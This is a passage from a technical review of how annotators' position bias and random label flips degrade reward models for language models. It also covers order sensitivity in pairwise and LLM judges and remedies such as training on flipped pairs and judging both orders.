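| 10% | 0.9 | 20% | 72% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 40% | 82% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 60% | 89% |
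| 50% | 17.4 | 100% | 100% |

The reward margin, the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, fell much faster. In Wu's fitted curves, DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are. For position bias to halve DeBERTa's margin, annotators would have to lapse on about a third of comparisons or have a shift with a first-choice share of at least 79%.

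Wu treats the contrast as a warning, because a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the weakening signal. The earlier formulas also predict this contrast, since random flips shrink the gaps without changing which response is ahead, and accuracy depends only on that order. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing at 50% corruption, but the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence didn't grow.

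The flip rates at which the models' margins halved fit the formulas less well. With unlimited data, a flip rate of 16.3% halves a gap of 2.7, a plausible size for DeBERTa. But a flip rate of 25% halves even the smallest gap, and larger gaps halve at lower rates, so Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula allows. Something other than the labels' win rates must have kept its margins up, possibly overconfident fitting, which widens gaps.

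Rankings can also change much more than accuracy does. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen without corruption, because models trained on the same labels with different seeds also rank some pairs differently.

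### Selecting responses with a corrupted model

Wu tested whether the changed rankings matter by using the reward models to choose responses. A small language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected its highest-scoring response among the first N, with N from 1 to 64, and the model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selections as the "gold" judge. With no corruption, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption grew and vanished at 50%.

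This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so neither compressing the scores nor retuning β changes its result. The loss comes from rankings that the model got wrong because its labels carried too little information. Near a tie, flipping a fraction ρ of the labels leaves (1 − 2ρ)² of the information, so 160,800 labels with 10% flipped carry about as much information as 103,000 unflipped ones, and with 30% flipped, about as much as 26,000. A shift with a first-choice share of 60% would leave them with about as much as 148,000.

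The zero gain at 50% is inevitable, because those labels are coin flips. Wu also points out that the highest score from every corrupted model rose as N grew, which gives an illusion of progress. This would happen with any scores, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 4.

The gold judge is a weak standard because it was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels and inherits whatever position bias those annotators had. A fall in the gold score therefore measures distance from that model's preferences. Wu's crowdworkers agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time, and Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of those labels are noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives noise estimates for public preference datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%.

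When independent sources of error flip labels, their shrinkage factors multiply. If 12.5% of the original labels are wrong, small reward gaps shrink to 0.75 of their true size, and swapping another 16.3% of the labels shrinks them to 0.51. A mild position bias therefore shrinks these gaps by the same proportion in noisy data as in clean data.

### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

Position mostly decides near ties, so the most relevant test in Wu is the one that corrupted a selected 30% of the pairs. The "hard swap" condition corrupted the pairs with the smallest reward margins, and the "easy swap" condition corrupted those with the largest. Hard swaps nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while easy swaps left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 40% of test pairs after hard swaps and 23% after easy ones, compared with 20.4% when the corrupted pairs were chosen at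 random.

At first sight this is bad news for position bias, but the test is harsher than anything random display order can produce. The appendix defines corruption as swapping the chosen and rejected labels, and the name "hard swap" implies that Wu reversed every selected pair outright. Position bias under random order can at worst turn a close pair into a coin flip. If response i is better by 0.3, the share of labels it wins under each treatment is:

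| Treatment of a pair with a gap of 0.3 | Labels won by the better response |
|---|---|
| No bias | 57.4% |
| Shift, first-choice share 80% | 54.8% |
| Position decides every label | 50.0% |
| Every label reversed | 42.6% |

Only the last row teaches the model the wrong ranking.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model. Reversing the labels on a pair moves the better response's win rate from 57% to 43% when the gap is 0.3, and from 95% to 5% when the gap is 3. Reversed labels should therefore do far more damage on easy pairs than on close ones. Wu's argument that close pairs drive most of what a reward model learns is true of correct labels, because each label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome. A correct label shifts them with a strength of 0.5 at a tie and only 0.05 at a gap of 3, but a reversed label at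 a gap of 3 shifts them in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.95.

Other evidence from the same dataset makes this more puzzling. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted 512 HH-RLHF pairs by the gap that a trained reward model gave them and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. If the labels on the closest pairs are close to random, reversing them should change little. Wu's appendix doesn't explain how the margins were computed, and the outcome depends heavily on which pairs were in the "hard" group. Until someone repeats Wu's test with a stated measure of closeness, it is weak evidence about near ties.

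To deal with the unreliable labels, Lin and colleagues dropped the closest pairs before training, which improved the reward models' calibrated accuracy and the policies trained with them. Such filtering would also remove many of the labels determined by position.

Reversing labels also does a lot of damage when the reversals follow a pattern that the model can learn. Xu and colleagues built a noise model that estimates each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, and they reversed the label on every pair above 80%. They then used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a small language model, on AI-scored pairs from UltraFeedback. Its accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 68.2% to 61.8% with 10% of labels reversed and to 58.6% with 20%. These losses, 6.4 and 9.6 points, are several times DeBERTa's under random swaps, though the data, model and training method all differ.

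A position bias that grows with length would also concentrate errors in long pairs. With random order, though, those labels would still favor the better response at least half the time, provided both responses gain equally from coming first. These results are a more relevant warning if one response gains more than the other.

### Does noise make models rely on length?

HH-RLHF reward models slightly favour longer responses even with the original labels. In Wu's abridged account, the correlation between reward and length grows from 0.16 with those labels to 0.39 at 50% corruption. However, the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which reflects how closely the scores follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.22 at 10% and 20% corruption and 0.29 at 30%, then falls to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores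 bunch near zero.

The rise up to 30% is real on a single measure, but position biases of the size seen in humans mostly fall at or below the first step, from 0.16 to 0.22. The formulas don't predict even that rise, because random flips shrink the values of length and quality by similar proportions, which would leave their ratio about the same. Limited data is a likely explanation. Length is easy to learn from a few thousand labels, while quality is subtle, so noise may erase more of what the model learns about quality. At 50% the labels contain no systematic information about length or quality, so the 0.39 must come from the model's starting point, its training or chance patterns in the labels.

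Randomly labelled ties can have the opposite effect. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed how preference training picks up features that happen to accompany the preferred response, and proposed adding ties to the data as a remedy. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) built pairs of equally good responses that differed only in such a feature and chose each winner by a coin flip. If the model already scores the two responses equally, these labels change nothing on average. If it scores one higher, they tend to narrow the gap, and the effect is stronger when the gap is wider.

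One experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and safety training data in which the preferred response usually had more emojis. In the test data, the preferred response usually had fewer, so a model that had learned to reward emojis would do badly. The model chose correctly 59.3% of the time with 500 randomly selected ties in its training data, and 68.4% of the time with the 500 ties to which an earlier model had given the largest gaps.

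If the order is random, an annotator who always picks the left response would label these ties the same way. Position bias on true ties therefore doesn't teach a reward model to give higher scores for length or emojis, and may even weaken that tendency. Wu's random swaps also affect pairs that differ in quality, which removes information the model needs.

### Tests closer to position bias

The nearest match to lapses comes from Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2's graded labels and replaced some labels with a level drawn at random. Lapses under random display order also produce random winners, so the share of replaced labels is close to a lapse rate. The models used a loss that learns the boundaries between the seven levels, and two standard benchmarks measured their accuracy:

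| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A lapse rate of 25%, which means a first-choice share of 62.5%, cost 3.9 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other.

In their second test, they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, to imitate annotators who misjudge how strong a preference is. Annotators who all shift their labels one level towards the first response would produce the same pattern under random order. Even when every label was moved, accuracy was 84.6% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, almost the same as without noise. RewardBench accuracy was lower, at 80.8%, when only 75% of the labels were moved, so differences of 3 or 4 points on that benchmark could be chance.

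This result is encouraging, but the test is milder than flipping labels in a forced choice between two responses. Moving a label one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response may therefore protect the labels from some position bias, as long as the loss uses those strength ratings.

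In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with ties, pairs whose two responses had equal scores but which ordinary DPO still treats as having a winner. Their method estimates during training whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, and discourages a large gap between the two responses when it suspects a tie. Its lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of ties rose from 0% to 30%. Arbitrary winners therefore seem to hurt ordinary training, probably because a flexible model that sees each pair with one label can memorize the winner instead of averaging over similar pairs. The comparison doesn't show how much worse DPO itself became.

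### Losses in the trained policy

Results from 2024 disagree about how much random label flips matter. Shen, Sharma and Qin reported that reward models tolerate flip rates below 30% to 40%, as Wu recounts. Gao, Alon and Metzler reported that 10% more flips can cut a policy's win rate by 30%, as Xu and colleagues recount. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a reward model can stay accurate while the policy gets worse.

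Luo and colleagues recently measured how flipped labels affect the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small language model, with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and used a separate reward model to compare its responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss. The win rate, averaged over three seeds, was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. By the earlier conversion, a lapse rate of 20% would lower the win rate by about 4 points. They kept β at 0.01 throughout, so part of the loss may be compression that retuning β would fix.

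Two correction methods avoided the loss. Luo and colleagues' reliability weighting and Cho and colleagues' method both scored between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. They beat ordinary DPO on unflipped labels, perhaps because UltraFeedback's own labels contain errors.

These methods are better suited to lapses than to shifts. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true rewards can't reliably tell from a single label whether it was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the gap between the two responses' true rewards. That is 50% at a tie, 27% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 4. Only lapses flip many labels on pairs with a large gap, where flips are easier to detect.

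## Models that read both responses in order

Most of the reward models in those noise experiments score one response at a time, so position bias can affect them only through their labels. Pairwise reward models read both responses together, and so do chatbots that developers prompt to act as judges. These models can have a position bias of their own, which affects every comparison they make after training, even if the developer randomized the display order for annotators.

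### The content part and the order part

A pointwise model scores each response separately, so it can't favour whichever comes first, but position can still matter within a single text. When Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option around in multiple-choice lists in *One Bias After Another*, the results of five pointwise reward models varied by 2% to 28%. Randomizing the order of two responses doesn't affect this problem.

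Let s(i, j) be the score that a pairwise model gives when it reads i first and j second, where a positive score means that it picks the first response. Without position bias, swapping the responses would reverse the sign and change nothing else. Any score is the sum of two parts:

content part = ½[s(i, j) − s(j, i)]

order part = ½[s(i, j) + s(j, i)]

Suppose s(i, j) is 1.8 and s(j, i) is 0.8. The content part is 0.5 in favour of i, and the order part is 1.3 in favour of the first response. The order part is larger, so the model picks whichever response comes first. If the content part were larger, the model would pick i in both orders.

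When the scores are log-odds and the bias is a constant shift, the content part is the reward gap Δ and the order part is b. If the two responses gain different amounts from coming first, the order part is u, as defined earlier, and the content part is Δ + v. Scoring both orders doesn't remove v, so it can't correct a bias that favours long responses.

### How 64.7% looked like 95.2%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes how the part of a score that depends on response order can mislead a researcher. Kirin trained a small evaluator on the internal activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its layers four times for every token. The evaluator read the activations for two replies and scored the pair. Kirin trained it on 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with the two replies swapped at random.

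The first version of the paper tested this evaluator on 8,552 new pairs, always with the human-preferred reply first, and reported 95.2% accuracy. In the third version, from November 2026, Kirin reran the test and got 94.9%, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. The order part was typically one and a half times the size of the content part. It favoured the first reply by an average of 1.26, which Kirin calls the order offset. The content part alone gave 64.7% accuracy.

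In 75.8% of pairs the evaluator picked the first reply in both orders. The two accuracy figures imply that it picked the human-preferred reply both times in about 19% of pairs and the rejected reply both times in about 5%.

The evaluator's accuracy had seemed to peak after the second pass through the training data (epoch 2) and then collapse, which the first version attributed to the learning-rate schedule. The offset is a better explanation:

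| Epoch | Order offset | Preferred reply always first | Random order | Both orders, content part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.53 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| 2 | +1.26 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% |
| 3 | +0.83 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| 4 | −0.04 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% |

Kirin had checked the first version for an order effect by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which looked good, but this check couldn't detect the offset because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

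Testing in random order stops the offset from inflating accuracy, because the offset then helps the preferred reply in half the pairs and hurts it in the other half. Each score still contains the offset, though, and when the order part is larger than the content part, the random order determines the verdict. At epoch 2 this happened in about three quarters of the pairs, which is why random-order accuracy was only 57.1%.

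Randomizing order helps less with pairwise models, which read both responses in order. A pointwise model trained on biased human labels averages over the random orders of many comparisons, then gives each response a score that doesn't depend on order. With a pairwise model, the order is randomized when someone uses the model, so the effect of position bias averages out only if many verdicts are combined later.

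In the pairs that position decided, the evaluator's verdicts were no better than chance, but the content part still favoured the human-preferred reply about 60% of the time.

### Order sensitivity in current models

Some pairwise reward models for language models are nearly as sensitive to order as Kirin's small, experimental evaluator. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with each pair of responses in the dataset's original order, in reverse, and in a random order. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a model can tell which response follows the instructions, RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time in one fixed order and 29.6% in the other.

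Changing the response order can't change accuracy by more than the share of pairs whose verdict changes, so order decided at least 46% of RRM-7B's verdicts. Its accuracy in random order was 51.0%. That figure alone suggests that the model knew almost nothing about the task, and it doesn't show whether the effect of order was hiding something useful.

The same calculation works for other models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) has judges choose between a correct and an incorrect formal mathematical proof. *Event2Reward* (2026) introduces a model that compares two attempts by a robot at the same task. Rubric-ARM, Xu, Liu and colleagues' own model, writes criteria for the prompt and then judges the responses against them.

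| Model | Task | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy in the other | Verdicts decided by order, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Formal proofs | 94.9% | 9.8% | 85% |
| RRM-7B | Following instructions | 75.8% | 29.6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Formal proofs | 85.0% | 69.7% | 15% |
| Event2Reward | Robot attempts | 99.3% | 92.6% | 7% |
| Rubric-ARM | Following instructions | 71.8% | 71.0% | 1% |

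Most judges in *FormalRewardBench* favored the first proof, but a few, including GPT-4o, favored the second. The Event2Reward model also did better when the successful attempt came second.

The last column gives only the minimum share of verdicts that change with response order. A model that favors the first response in some pairs and the second in others could be equally accurate in both orders and still change many verdicts. For Event2Reward, the minimum is close to the actual share, 7.2% of pairs. Comparing the two verdicts for each pair is a safer check. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the look of generated videos, does this for a general pairwise model called UniRM, whose verdict changed in 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another.

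As with human annotators, position matters most when the responses are equally good. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gave judges 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements, and allowed them to declare a tie. Llama-3.1-8B never declared a tie and chose by position in 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B chose by position in 32 pairs and consistently favoured one answer in 27. The larger Qwen2.5-32B mostly declared ties and chose by position in 5 pairs.

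### Training on both orders

The standard remedy in training is to add a flipped copy of each pair, with the two responses swapped and the label changed to match. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2's human preferences by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a comparison of the two responses and then name the better one. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained with flipped copies and 86.8 without them.

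Wang and colleagues suggest that the flipped copies reduce the effect of position bias in the labels, but the 1.3-point gain is modest and uneven. The score rose from 76.1 to 82.2 on difficult chat comparisons but fell by about a point on both ordinary chat and reasoning. Flipping also doubles the number of training examples, which could explain some of the gain, and Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each order.

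Flipped copies also change what the model learns from biased annotators. Suppose the labels follow the shift model. If the pairwise model reads each pair only in the order the annotator saw, then with enough data it can learn the true gap Δ as its content part and the annotators' bias b as its order part. Scoring both orders would then recover Δ, much as an order term does for a pointwise model. If flipped copies are added, each label appears in both orders, so the model learns the pooled preference probability. Its order part goes to zero, but its content part is the compressed gap instead of Δ. The difference is negligible for human biases as mild as HelpSteer2's.

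A reward model can have position bias even when its training data are balanced. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise reward model for creative writing, starting with example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders and included both versions of each, which left 1,000 balanced examples. The model trained on these examples tended to favor the second response.

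Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs then moved the model's average first-choice share to about 50%, but the share still varied a lot between training batches. To reduce this variation, Jia and colleagues gave a correct verdict more weight the less often the model had picked that position in the batch. If it picked the first response in 60 of 100 pairs, a correct choice of the first response got a weight of 0.8 and a correct choice of the second got 1.2. With this weighting, the variation visibly shrank.

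Even if a model steadily picks the first response 50% of the time, order may still affect its individual scores, because biases toward the first and second response can cancel out, as they can between annotators. Newer methods therefore train directly for consistency. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes one that rewards a judge both for being correct and for reaching the same verdict in both orders. *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a judgment as correct only if it holds in both orders. By that measure, ordinary fine-tuning improved its model by 1.4 points and consistency-aware training by 5.3.

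Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the responses during training. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the five models differ in many other ways. Rubric-RM, an earlier model that also writes criteria first, was nearly as stable.

### One random order or both

A developer can use a pairwise model to label training pairs or to reward a policy directly. A fixed order is the worst choice. If the policy's new response always comes first and a reference response second, a model that strongly favors the first response will pick the new one nearly every time, and the policy will learn little from the comparison.

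*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents on a judge's comparisons of their attempts, with each pair shown in random order. Rubric-ARM reads each pair in both orders. In reinforcement learning, its reward is 1 if the new response wins both times, ½ if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. To make labels for direct preference optimization, Xu, Liu and colleagues keep only the pairs in which the same response wins in both orders.

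Judging a pair once in random order gives the same expected reward as averaging the verdicts from both orders. If the judge always picks the first response in some pair, a single random-order verdict is 1 or 0 with equal probability, while the two-order average is always ½. Averaging verdicts therefore removes this noise but doesn't undo compression, whereas averaging scores does both. In the earlier example, the content part is 0.5 and the order part is 1.3. If the scores are log-odds, response i would win 85.8% of the time when first and 31.0% when second. The average, 58.4%, corresponds to a gap of only 0.34, while averaging the scores recovers the full 0.5.

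The second reading doubles the cost, and the same money could pay for judging twice as many pairs once. Kirin's figures allow a rough comparison under the earlier rule that a label with error rate ρ keeps (1 − 2ρ)² of its information near a tie. At epoch 2, a verdict in one random order carried 2.0% as much information as a perfect label, while the content part from both orders carried 8.6%, more than four times as much for twice the cost. At epoch 4, with the offset gone, the figures were 9.1% and 9.4%, so the second reading added almost no information.

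If a judge reports only verdicts and order decides more than roughly half of them, judging each pair in both orders gives more information per call than judging new pairs once. Otherwise, judging new pairs once gives more. This assumes that new pairs are free and that the developer wants to learn about a feature that wins only slightly more than half the time. UniRM is below the threshold on both video benchmarks, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is far above it. A developer can estimate how often order decides a judge's verdicts by running a few hundred pairs in both orders.

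Discarding the pairs on which the two orders disagree loses less information than it seems to. At epoch 2, Kirin's evaluator was consistent in only 24% of pairs, but it was right in about 79% of those, and they held about as much information as the content parts of all the pairs. The pairs kept would be mostly lopsided, though, so a reward model trained on them would see few close comparisons.

The closest direct comparison is in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a single call to an AI judge against a vote of four calls, using two wordings of the instructions with the responses in both orders. The vote never has a higher expected squared error than one call. But on 120 new items, averaged over eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule, the single call was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

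Ties explain most of this. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer every time it comes first and 20% of the time it comes second. One call in random order is right 60% of the time. Four calls, two in each order, can't produce a majority for the wrong answer, but they tie 64% of the time. The vote is right 36% of the time if ties count as failures, and 68% if a coin flip breaks them.

Real judges behave much like this. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, which makes its answers less random, the share of even splits rose from 19% to 39%. In 905 of the 929 even splits across five sets of calls at temperature 0, all four calls picked the answer shown first. A tie needn't count as a failure in reward modelling, because a reward of ½ records it correctly.

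Exact balance matters less with more calls per item. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read one response and choose a score from a list, and found that the order of the scores affected the choice. Scores from ten calls in random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as scores from ten calls in exactly balanced orders, and judges that benefited from varying the order got about two-thirds of the gain from the first three calls. Two responses have only two possible orders, so exact balance takes two calls. Two independent coin flips would give the same order twice half the time, and the average would then keep the full order effect.
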